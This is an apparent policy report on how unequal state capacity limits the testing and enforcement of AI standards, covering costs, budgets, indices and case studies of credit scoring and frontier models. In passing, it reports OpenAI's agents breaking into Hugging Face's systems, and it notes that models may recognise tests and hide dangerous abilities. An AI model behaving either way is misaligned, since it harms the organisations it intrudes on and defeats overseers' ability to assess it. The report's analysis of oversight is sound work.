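# The gap between large and small states in checking and enforcing AI standards

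## What it takes to check and enforce an AI standard

An AI standard is a requirement for an artificial intelligence system or the company behind it. A handful of large jurisdictions write most of these standards, but people in almost every country use the systems they cover. A standard has little effect until someone checks whether it is being met and acts on the result. Verification means establishing whether a system or firm meets the standard, using evidence beyond the maker's word. Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach, such as a fine, a ban, or the loss of a licence or contract.

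Checking and enforcing an AI standard both require staff, money, computing power, access to the system, legal powers and some leverage over the firm. The capacity gap is the large difference between states in these means. A small or poor state can adopt a larger neighbour's AI law word for word and still be unable to test the system, inspect its maker or collect the penalty.

### Who writes the standards

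Legislatures make binding law, and regulators and courts apply it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work) to give authorities documentation and carry out formal checks. These duties extend to companies headquartered overseas, as Dias notes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief from the non-profit Partnership on AI.

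Voluntary technical standards come chiefly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose committees draw their experts from national standards organisations. Their standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can pay a certification body to confirm that it complies.

Governments have negotiated international commitments on AI, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct for developers and the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. These commitments carry political weight, but no court enforces them. Many states had no part in them. Dias cites a 2024 survey by a United Nations advisory body, which found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven non-UN initiatives it examined. The UN has since set up a wider forum, the Global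 Dialogue on AI Governance, and planned its first meeting for July 2026, with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* as a common scientific starting point.

### Evaluation, audit and conformity assessment

An evaluation tests properties of an AI model or system, such as its error rate, bias or dangerous abilities. An audit is a structured examination of a system, its documents or its maker against stated criteria, and it often includes evaluations. A conformity assessment is the formal procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets a standard before anyone sells or uses it. For example, running a tool that reads chest X-rays on 5,000 images with known diagnoses is an evaluation. Checking the results, the maker's records and the hospital's complaints file against the medical-device rules is an audit. The approval process that the law requires before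 the tool's first sale is a conformity assessment.

People in the field use the words more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as an evaluation any activity that measures the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) is stricter about audits, which must be independent, examine a specific system in use or close to it, and produce documented findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and by this test they accept only three of their own six bodies of work as audits.

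Galdon Clavell and Magaard stress that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's governance processes and documentation, not the behaviour of any system. A regulator who receives this certificate from a foreign vendor learns that the vendor has procedures for managing AI, but somebody still has to test whether the product works on the local population.

### The six requirements

To check and enforce an AI standard, a state needs legal authority over the firm, access to the system and its documents, people who can test the system, computing power and test data, a way to judge the results, and a penalty large enough to matter to the firm.

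A state can exercise legal authority most easily over a firm that has an office, a licence or money in the country. If the firm has none of these, its home state's law may also be an obstacle. Dias gives the example of the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which bars American companies from handing personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the two governments have a suitable treaty or agreement.

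Testers' access to an AI system ranges from black-box access, where they can only send queries and see the outputs, to access to the model's internal workings, its training records and the staff who built it. A refusal of access can prevent an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records across government databases in the Indian state of Telangana. The authorities denied Amnesty access, and it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

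Testers need to know statistics, machine learning, law and the field in which the system operates. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists officials, lawyers, auditors and domain specialists among the people a government needs to govern systems in use. Testing also takes time. Dias describes how local evaluators adapted a well-known English test of social bias, which did not cover caste, for use in India. Before the first experiment, they reviewed the question templates by hand, had annotators check the templates' relevance, machine-translated them into seven languages, had translators correct the results and devised new metrics.

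How much computing power and data a check requires depends on what it is meant to detect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured this by training small neural networks as auditors and varying their access, data and computing power. In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Across 1,650 small models, more queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimate far more than access to the model's internals. Internal access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to catch a developer who reported the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. The models in both tasks were tiny, and those in the fairness task had only five inputs, so the exact trade-off may not hold for a commercial product. But the broad contrast is plausible,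 because a fairness gap is a property of outputs, while a dishonest developer can alter an output more easily than many layers of internal signals.

Test results can be hard to judge. Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The event the model predicted happens to about 3 children in 1,000, and most of the 0.94 came from correctly ranking the great majority who were never in danger. An official who saw only that score would have approved the model, although at the threshold that triggered alerts it missed 27 percent of the children to whom the event happened.

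To enforce a standard, a state needs a sanction that outweighs the cost of compliance, and it has to be able to withstand retaliation. Dias notes that the obligations the EU placed on foreign companies drew threats of tariffs, and that most developing economies, especially those that depend on aid, lack the leverage to resist such pressure.

### A credit-scoring system on an island of 300,000

In a hypothetical island state of 300,000 people, the central bank licenses three commercial banks and the data protection office employs three specialists. That staffing is realistic. In *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox*, a presentation on small island states for the UN's telecommunications agency, Shareef (2026) says many such regulators have between one and five specialist staff. The largest bank rents a credit-scoring system from a foreign vendor. Residents of the outer islets complain that the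 system rejects them too often, and the law forbids lenders to discriminate by place of origin.

The central bank has no authority over the vendor, but it licenses the lender and can order the lender to answer its questions. The lender has its own applications, scores and decisions, and it can run test applications through the system. But the vendor's formula and training data are probably trade secrets under the contract.

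A banking supervisor who knows lending statistics and a consultant hired for some weeks would be enough staff. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report thirteen light assessments of AI systems in Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific, each of which found risks the developers could act on. Those developers had willingly given access to their code and data, with the funder's encouragement, but a vendor under suspicion might not.

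An ordinary laptop supplies the computing power. Data is the difficulty, because the island is small. Suppose the lender receives 4,000 applications a year, 200 of them from the islets, and approves 60 percent of the mainlanders and 50 percent of the islet residents. The gap is ten percentage points. Its margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 3,800 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

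or seven points either way, so the true gap could be anything from three points to seventeen. For a subgroup of 40 young women from the islets the margin would be about sixteen points, and a ten-point gap could be pure chance. Shareef proposes that vendors give 30 days' notice of any change to a model and keep a fairness measure, the difference in true positive rates, within five points. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the system approves. One year's loans on this island could not show whether the system stayed within that limit. The supervisor can pool several years of records, or send through pairs of invented applications that differ only in address, which shows how the system treats an address but not whether its scores predict who repays.

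The supervisor then has to judge whether it is acceptable that islet residents are approved at 0.83 times the rate of mainlanders. When Eticas audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian tool that warns hospital staff of deteriorating patients, it treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. If the supervisor applies the same range, the scoring system narrowly passes, although the margin of error extends down to about 0.72. Lower incomes on the islets might also explain part of the gap. The supervisor would most like to know whether the vendor's training data included people similar to islet residents, but only the vendor can answer that. Eticas found that the Latin American child-welfare model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. It could establish this because the institution that had funded the system arranged broad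 access to the data.

The sanction works on the lender, which needs its licence. The central bank can forbid the lender to use the scores or require a loan officer to review each refusal. But it cannot make the vendor explain the model or retrain it, because the vendor has no duty to the island to do so and stands to lose only one small client.

### A frontier model reached over the internet

Many of the same islanders use a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Parliament copies a foreign rule that bans developers from offering a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks. The chatbot model's developer has no office, licence or bank account on the island. Parliament can claim jurisdiction over the developer, but on a strict reading the regulator can take enforcement no further because it has nobody on the island to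 serve with an order.

The regulator can still buy a subscription and query the chatbot like any customer, with the safeguards switched on. A specialist institute gets much more access. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) records that the institute, a British government body, tested these OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Developers grant such access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and larger powers than the island have gone without it. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported a survey of eight European cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, while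 OpenAI offered them its latest model. In September, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described the first Anthropic release that Britain's AI Security Institute had not tested beforehand. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that OpenAI might also withhold models, but by December the institute was publishing tests of OpenAI's newest model.

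Even investigators invited to a company's offices may face tight limits. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation over six days. Goyal and colleagues note that they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

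A lack of staff would stop the attempt next. The British institute's hardest cyber test simulates the computer network of a fictional company, and it took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Three officials with other duties could not build such a test, let alone replace it each time a new model solves it.

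More computing power would not make up for the missing access. When Goyal and colleagues trained networks to detect lies by four large language models, most of the benefit of access came from initial access to the models' internal signals, which a subscriber does not get. If it could afford the machines, the regulator could examine these signals in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the strongest frontier models are not open-weight.

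No one yet has a settled way to judge the result, either. The institute called its December findings a minimum estimate of what the models can do, and its simulated network had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show how the models would fare against a defended company. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. The island would therefore be asking for more certainty than any state has.

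The last step is to impose a sanction. The developer would not pay a fine. Blocking the chatbot would barely hurt the developer but would hurt the islanders considerably, and Shareef describes this choice between accepting the vendor's terms and limiting citizens' access. The government can still take smaller measures, such as refusing to buy the chatbot for schools and clinics, and officials with a subscription can question it in the local language and publish its mistakes.

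### Small states and emerging economies

A small state is one with a small population, but organizations use different cut-offs. The Commonwealth counts 33 of its 56 members as small states, usually those with fewer than 1.5 million people. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Small States Digest* says that larger members such as Jamaica and Papua New Guinea also qualify because they share many of the same characteristics. The World Bank also uses 1.5 million, and its *Small States at a Glance* lists 33 client countries below that line, 14 of them with fewer than 200,000 people. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations, sets its limit at about ten million. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, puts the Forum's membership at 108 countries at all levels of development.

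None of these lines marks a sudden change. Han (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Population Thresholds And Classification Stability*, tested the World Bank's threshold of 1.5 million people on data for emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2024. Economic volatility and openness to trade declined smoothly as population rose, with no break at the threshold or anywhere else. Capacity to check AI probably also changes gradually with population, though Han did not study it.

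Small size and low income weaken a state in different ways. India is an emerging economy, meaning a low- or middle-income country, but it has more than 1.4 billion people. It has engineers, its own AI safety institute and, by the figures that Dias cites, the second-largest share of visitors to ChatGPT after the United States, so a developer has reason to listen to its government. It lacks enough public money for testing and enough tests that fit its languages and forms of discrimination. Iceland, Malta and Qatar, all members of the World Bank (2023) forum for small states, can pay for computers and foreign consultants. But they cannot buy a market that a large developer would worry about losing, or more borrowers to make a bias measurable. The invented island with 200 applicants would have the same trouble if it were rich. A state that is both small and poor has both sets of problems, and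 help designed for one may do little for the other.

Governments and researchers have proposed four main responses to the capacity gap. A state can build its own capacity, with trained staff, laboratories and legal powers. It can rely on the checks of other states, either by using a foreign regulator's assessment in its own decisions or by agreeing with other governments to accept each other's certificates. It can join other states in funding an institution that tests and inspects for all of them. Or it can fit AI rules to the institutions it already has, such as bank supervisors, health regulators and procurement offices, and limit those rules to what the institutions can check.

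## How wide the gap is

Several organisations have published figures on the capacity gap, covering public money, computing power, laws and institutions, and the teams that respond to computer attacks. The figures come from different years and use different methods, and some measure a country's readiness to use AI rather than its ability to check it.

### Public money

Dias compared how much governments allocated to AI safety work in 2025. The last column of the table shows each allocation per person, based on rounded population figures.

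| Government | Allocation, 2025 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $82 million | 24 cents |
| United Kingdom | $65 million | 94 cents |
| European Union | $51 million | 11 cents |
| Canada | $36.5 million | 89 cents |
| Brazil | about $7 million | 3 cents |
| India | about $2 million | 0.14 cents |

The comparison is rough. The American figure is an amount requested in a budget submission to Congress, and most of the others come from a policy paper of October 2024. The Indian and Brazilian figures are initial allocations for "trust and safety", and both governments may pay for similar work under other headings. A dollar also buys more of an engineer's time in Delhi than in London, though not more time on an American cloud service. Adjusting for these factors would narrow the thirtyfold difference between Britain and India but is unlikely to close it.

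Testing a given model costs much the same whether a country has 300,000 people or 1.4 billion, so a regulator's total budget matters more than its spending per head. Even if the hypothetical island of 300,000 people matched Britain's spending per head, the highest in the table, its AI regulator would have about $280,000 a year. That would pay for a handful of staff, which is what many small island regulators have.

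Later evidence on funding is less exact. In a survey in the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, against 15 percent in high-income countries. Agencies rarely say they have too much money, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either percentage. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 mostly large countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Only seven had what it calls relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combines dedicated budgets, training for civil servants and audits of the government's own AI.

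### Computing power

In 2025 the United States held 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15 percent, and all other countries together held 10 percent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took these shares from a study of AI supercomputers. The panel also reports that 59 notable new models came from institutions in the United States that year, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world.

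These shares include only the clusters that researchers know about, and private companies own many of them, so an American regulator cannot simply use the American share. The shares are also a better guide to who can build a frontier model than to who can test one, because developers need clusters of this size for training, while most tests run on a small fraction of one. A tester mainly needs to know whether it can get access to a suitable machine and what an hour on it costs.

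Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models, according to Dias. Testers elsewhere have to rent machines abroad. In December 2025, Google charged from about $500 a month for its weakest AI chips to $64,000 for its most powerful. The three largest cloud providers hold more than 60 percent of the market, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and some of them, including Google, also develop the models that a regulator might want to test.

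Renting abroad can also break the law at home if the test data are personal. When AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, assessed AI safety, it had to comply with Kenya's Data Protection Act and other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders. It resorted to federated learning, in which a model trains on data that never leave the local device, and blockchain encryption, both of which are difficult and expensive. Dias argues that anonymising the data could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost, but the law did not allow it.

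### What one evaluation costs

Dias cites the documented resources used to run HELM, Stanford University's broad 2022 test of language models. HELM scored 30 models across 42 scenarios on seven measures, such as accuracy, bias and toxicity. This took 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and running the open models took about 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs.

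Google's rental prices give a rough value for those hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the cheapest chip costs about 68 cents an hour, and 19,500 hours on it would cost about $13,000. The price of $64,000 a month appears to be for a machine with eight top-end chips, which gives

19,500 × $64,000 / (730 × 8) ≈ $214,000.

The cheapest chips could not hold the largest models, and the most powerful would finish in fewer hours than the older chips Stanford used, so the realistic cost probably lies between the two estimates. With the $38,001 added, the total would be between $51,000 and $252,000, or $1,700 to $8,400 per model. The island's regulator could afford that for the two or three chatbots its residents use most.

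But a test of this kind now reveals much less than it did in 2022. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives several reasons. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests. They may have memorised published answers during training, so testers increasingly keep their questions private. Some models can recognise a test and could hide dangerous abilities during it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, must be tested in a working environment, such as a simulated computer network. These environments cost more to build than a list of questions, and the panel notes that few organisations have invested enough to build them.

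An estimate for an agent test has two parts, the cost of running it and the cost of building it. For the first part, suppose that a test has 100 tasks and that the model tries each one ten times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. (If it succeeds half the time, ten attempts still leave a margin of error of about 31 points either way on a single task.) Suppose also that each attempt uses 5 million tokens, at an average price of $5 per million. Running the test on one model then costs

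100 × 10 × 5 × $5 = $25,000.

It also uses 5 billion tokens, about twelve times as many as Stanford's researchers used per model.

Building the test costs more. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months on its hardest cyber test. Four engineers working that long, at $150,000 a year each, would cost $250,000. That brings the total to $275,000, almost the island's entire annual budget, for one test of one kind of danger. A team half as large would still use more than half the budget. India's $2 million would pay for seven such tests at the full price, and Britain's $65 million for more than two hundred.

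Checking an ordinary system in local use costs far less. Eight weeks of a consultant's time at $1,000 a day comes to $40,000, so the island could examine a credit-scoring system, a hospital tool and a welfare system for less than half the price of the agent test. The cost of other forms of supervision varies more. The World Bank cites operating costs from about $25,000 to more than $1 million for regulatory sandboxes in financial technology, where firms try out products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

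All these sums apply only where a suitable test already exists in the right language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI evaluation tools cover only a small fraction of them. Many governments would therefore have to pay for translation and local adaptation before they could run even a standard test.

### Who can assess a frontier model

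In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel has 40 members from all regions of the United Nations, and its report represents a broad consensus among them. They reviewed published research and did not survey governments, so their conclusion is an expert judgement and is not based on a list of countries. They cite a 2024 journal article for the related claim that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

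Fewer than 40 percent of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, which make up a frontier assessment. The sample includes the United States, China, Britain, Japan and Germany, so the share among all the world's states must be much lower. In November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that many poorer countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as security breaches, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

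A country can also have AI expertise in one office and lack it in others. Britain has one of the best-funded AI safety institutes, yet the World Bank cites a study by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which found that British regulators for competition, health, finance and communications were all short of AI knowledge and skills. A safety institute can test a model for cyberattack skills, but these regulators would have to deal with a biased hospital tool or lending system.

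### Laws, institutions and enforcement

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI is the broadest count of AI laws and institutions. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, worked with regional experts to score 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Zawya reported an average score of about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North, roughly the rich world, averaged 55, while those in the Global South averaged 27 and African countries averaged 22.

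There was evidence that governments had acted on their active frameworks (laws, strategies and guidelines) in 55 percent of cases, and in 45 percent of cases in the Global South. In the South, 78 percent of frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the North. A regulator cannot fine anyone for breaching a non-binding framework, so this difference probably matters more for enforcement than the difference in average scores.

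The average Southern country's frameworks cover 4.7 of the index's topics, up 88 percent from 2.5 in the first edition. The Northern average rose 35 percent, from 8.2 to 11.1. Coverage has grown faster in the South in relative terms, but the gap between the two averages has widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

Rich countries also find enforcement harder than legislation. In 2025 the World Bank assessed data protection in 53 economies against a minimum package of legal rules, institutions and enforcement practices, using regulators' own answers. Countries at every income level fell short on implementation and enforcement, including those with strong laws. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data. The fine remains unenforced, and the company has not deleted the data. Regulators have had years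 of practice with data protection, while AI rules are newer and harder to test against.

### Incident response teams

When an AI system helps someone break into a bank or a ministry, a computer security incident response team is usually the first to work out what happened, and its findings can be the only evidence a regulator has. According to the World Bank, hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. High-income countries host more than 500 response teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association in the field.

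One of these numbers counts teams and the other counts countries. Global Issues reports Gill as saying that high-income countries have 500 teams and low-income countries six, which confuses the two. A single rich country can have dozens of teams, because banks, telephone companies and universities run their own. The World Bank classes roughly 25 countries as low-income, so the figures suggest that about one in four of them has a team with recognised international links. The others may have teams outside the association, and the count doesn't measure a team's size or skill. Even so, regulators in most of the poorest countries would have no team with such links to call on.

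These teams deal with computer security in general. The World Internet Conference's assessors looked for channels for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and found relatively stable arrangements in six of the 24 countries they assessed. Most large states are also poorly prepared on this measure.

### What the indices miss

Several well-known rankings were not designed to measure the ability to check AI. The Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranked 193 countries in 2023 on how well their governments could use AI to improve public services. *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (2025) explains that one of the index's main parts gives governments points for having an AI strategy and adopting supporting laws. A small state can therefore gain points by publishing a strategy, even if it employs no one who could test an AI system. In the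 part on the technology sector, the gap between high-income and upper-middle-income countries is in some cases larger than the gaps between all the other income groups combined.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index measures readiness to adopt AI, based on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists 2023 scores of 0.771 for the United States, 0.698 for France and 0.635 for China. China ranks below France, although it has far more AI computing power and develops many more leading models. The ranking makes sense as a forecast of how smoothly AI will spread through an economy, but it would be misleading as a ranking of the ability to inspect AI.

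Rankings with similar names also disagree. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites an Inter-American Development Bank comparison of seven leading AI-readiness indices, which found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent between them. At a correlation of 0.47, one index accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in another (0.47 squared), and at 0.33, about 11 percent. Some disagreement is natural, since the indices have different purposes. But a government can look well prepared without having changed anything if it picks the index on which it does best.

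Albayaydh and Flechais argue that most capacity scores describe national institutions and give little information about whether those institutions reach people. They focus on a cybersecurity model that assessors have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries, mainly through workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups. A country can score well on public awareness because it ran a campaign, regardless of how many people the campaign reached. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, yet a domestic worker in Amman may not know that the living room camera sends pictures to her employer's phone, or where she could complain. Albayaydh and Flechais draw on earlier fieldwork in Jordan, studies from Kenya and China and fifteen published country reports, and present no new data. Their argument applies at least as strongly to AI, because people often don't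 know that an algorithm has rejected them and so never complain to the regulator.

The World Internet Conference assessed countries' rules separately from their actions. It checked 130 facts about each country, grouped into 22 indicators, and for the indicators on implementation it required records of enforcement, incident response or exercises since January 2024. Across its six fields of indicators, results were weaker for practice than for rules. Countries reached one of the top two of five tiers in 51 percent of cases for institutions and organisation, but in 36 percent for verification and compliance and 34 percent for technical testing. Accountability, which includes cross-border enforcement and the duties of developers and deployers, was lowest at 27 percent.

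Even here the bar can be low. On the indicator for laws and policies, a country reaches the second-highest tier, for those with relatively stable arrangements, if it has one item from a list of legal measures and has taken one regulatory action on a specific AI product. A bill that the government has submitted to the legislature counts as a legal measure, and a single meeting with a company counts as an action. The assessors relied on public documents and recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence, which favours governments that publish a lot. Most of the writing group came from Beijing institutions, and China is one of the countries they assessed. They avoided overall scores and rankings, which limits the room for bias but also makes countries harder to compare.

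A measure designed to show this gap would record how many people in each country can test an AI system, how many tests they completed in a year, how often developers gave them access, and what share of its fines the state collected. Existing indices cover some of this, but a country can score well on most of these indices without testing any AI systems.

### Singapore, Estonia and larger, poorer states

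Population is a poor guide to capacity when income differs. Singapore has about six million people, well under the Forum of Small States' limit of ten million. Its AI Verify Foundation has published a catalogue of tests for language models, which Dias recommends as a starting point for other governments. The catalogue covers ordinary skills such as sorting texts, specialist uses in law and medicine, and dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks. The World Bank records that Singapore's health regulator revised its guidelines for medical software in 2025 to deal with machine learning, under a law from 2007. India has more than 200 times as many people, but its 2025 safety allocation would not have covered eight agent tests at the price estimated above.

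In the 24-country assessment, high-income countries also scored clearly higher than the upper-middle-income and lowest-income groups, which scored about the same. The lowest-income group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and an average of three such different countries is weak evidence about poor countries in general. The World Internet Conference adds that income does not fully explain the results, since countries with similar overall readiness had different strengths.

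Estonia has about 1.4 million people, below even the World Bank's cut-off for small states, and EU law applies there directly. The 24-country assessment does not include Estonia, but it credits France, Germany and Italy with every EU regulation that binds them. By the same rule, Estonia would receive credit for the AI Act's duties on developers and deployers even if it had no one to check compliance. It would therefore look much like Germany in an index of laws, but might be nearer to Barbados in an index of testing staff.

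There is hardly any measurement of states that are both small and poor. The assessors chose their 24 countries partly for the amount of public information available, and every middle- or low-income country among them has tens of millions of people or more. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries, but that still leaves out more than a quarter of the UN's members.

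## The case for building each state's own capacity

The most direct way to narrow the capacity gap is for each state to train its own testers, pay them and give them legal powers. Advocates argue that every state needs enough capacity of its own to find out whether a system works for its people, to understand what foreign testers report, and to keep the experts who could advise its negotiators. Few of them expect a small state to match Britain's AI Security Institute.

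### Why a state might need its own testers

People who live with a problem are more likely to think of testing for it. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, asked Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities to adapt safety tests from the consortium MLCommons. According to Dias, they produced more than 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes, and found places where the original frameworks did not fit India. *Astra* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks written for India, similarly argues for adding caste, religion and geography to the biases testers look for.

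Local records also matter. Eticas audited Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital tool, using 2,874 patient records from a hospital in southern Brazil. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that among patients aged 18 to 39, the tool's alerts were right for 67.9 percent of the men but only 39.3 percent of the women. It also missed cases among these women at 1.43 times the comparison rate. A test on European patients might not have shown this. But Eticas is Spanish, so the audit is stronger evidence that Brazil needed Brazilian data than that it needed Brazilian auditors.

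Even a state that hires foreign testers needs people who can use the results. *Who Can Change Course?* draws on research into absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise outside knowledge and put it to work. If a health ministry receives a foreign report on a medical chatbot, someone has to ask which version the testers used, whether its safety filters were on, which languages they tried, and how many dangerous answers they counted as acceptable. A ministry with nobody to ask these questions has only the report's overall verdict to go on, and cannot challenge a supplier who disputes it.

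Rudra Chaudhuri adds a political argument in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). A US-led group called Pax Silica, the UN's Global Dialogue, a Chinese-led cooperation organisation and the frontier companies may all shape the coming standards. India has a voice in most of these forums, but he thinks it will have little influence without measurements of what works in India. He also argues that the armed forces should not rely on a seller's tests of a system that might one day inform decisions about the use of force. Testing such a system is the hardest task to hand to another state, because few armies would send it to a foreign laboratory. His argument about standards fits India better than most countries, because few others have a market that developers would worry about losing.

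### Five strategies for a regulator

Dias gives the fullest plan for building national capacity, with five strategies for "AI assurance", the work of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result.

To decide what to check, a government would first carry out a national risk assessment with technical experts, social scientists, journalists and the communities that AI systems affect. It would then list the qualities it wants systems to have. The list would differ from place to place. Dias names AI-assisted fraud as a leading concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry about environmental damage and the treatment of indigenous languages and data. Officials could start from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which contains more than 1,600 risks from 65 earlier frameworks.

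The regulator would then choose a way to test each quality. It might measure how many creditworthy applicants a lending system approves, or how many sick patients a diagnostic tool misses. Free software such as the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot can automate much of the testing. Dias suggests that countries unable to test systems could begin by checking an organisation's practices and its staff's qualifications. This would be cheaper, but it has the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and removes much of the reason for having national testers.

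To build skills, the government would pay for university courses, professional training, test data and computing power. Dias sees a role for free online courses where public money is short, and for grants and loans from development banks, foundations and companies. The UN has also proposed a fund for AI capacity.

Setting criteria means telling developers and testers what counts as good enough, through binding law, non-binding guidance or technical standards. Brazil's AI bill would require risk and impact assessments and let regulators accredit professional assessors. Dias warns against making the requirements for assessors too strict. Local assessors often train by unusual routes and struggle to get internationally recognised credentials, so a strict rule could drive them out and leave the market to foreign firms.

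Cooperation would supply what a country cannot pay for alone. Richer states can lend experts, share testing tools and offer cloud computing time, and poorer states can agree on joint positions before they negotiate standards.

Dias based this advice on desk research, consultations with a working group, and interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. They included people from civil society, assurance firms and universities, who know what testers lack but also stand to gain if governments buy more testing. Dias thanks Galdon Clavell among the contributors, so agreement between their two works is weaker evidence than agreement between independent works. The policy brief gives examples of each strategy but does not compare countries that followed the advice with those that did not.

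### India's institute

India announced an AI safety institute well before the institute was fully set up. In January 2025 the government said it would create the institute, with universities and companies taking on projects around a central hub, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already working to build safety and trust. Yet that spring the government was still looking for a director. The job advertisement, IndiaAI's *Director*, gave 2 June as the closing date and included "finalisation of its scope of work" among the duties. An advertisement from September, IndiaAI's *General Manager*, sought a manager to support the institute's "establishment and build-out".

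In October 2026 the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, said 13 safety projects were in place and more would follow once the government had formally set up the institute. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) also quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, who said the country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". His claim seems too harsh, given Tattle's prompts and the test of caste bias in seven languages, but both adapt foreign frameworks and neither came from the institute. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that India has also set up a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of expert advisers. Neither body has the job of testing models.

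The budget helps to explain the delay. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, includes the mission's five-year plan. Of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million rupees), computing power gets ₹4,563.36 crore and "Safe & Trusted AI" gets ₹20.46 crore. The safety allocation is 0.2 percent of the total, a fifth of what the plan sets aside for overheads and contingencies, and about $2.5 million over five years. The roughly $2 million that Dias compared with richer countries' yearly budgets is therefore probably a five-year sum, and India's yearly allocation is nearer $500,000.

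The mission as a whole is also behind its plan. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the mission spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25. The government then cut the 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and allotted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Spending and allocations for the first three of the mission's five financial years add up to about 18 percent of its planned funding.

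### Kenya, Brazil and newer bodies

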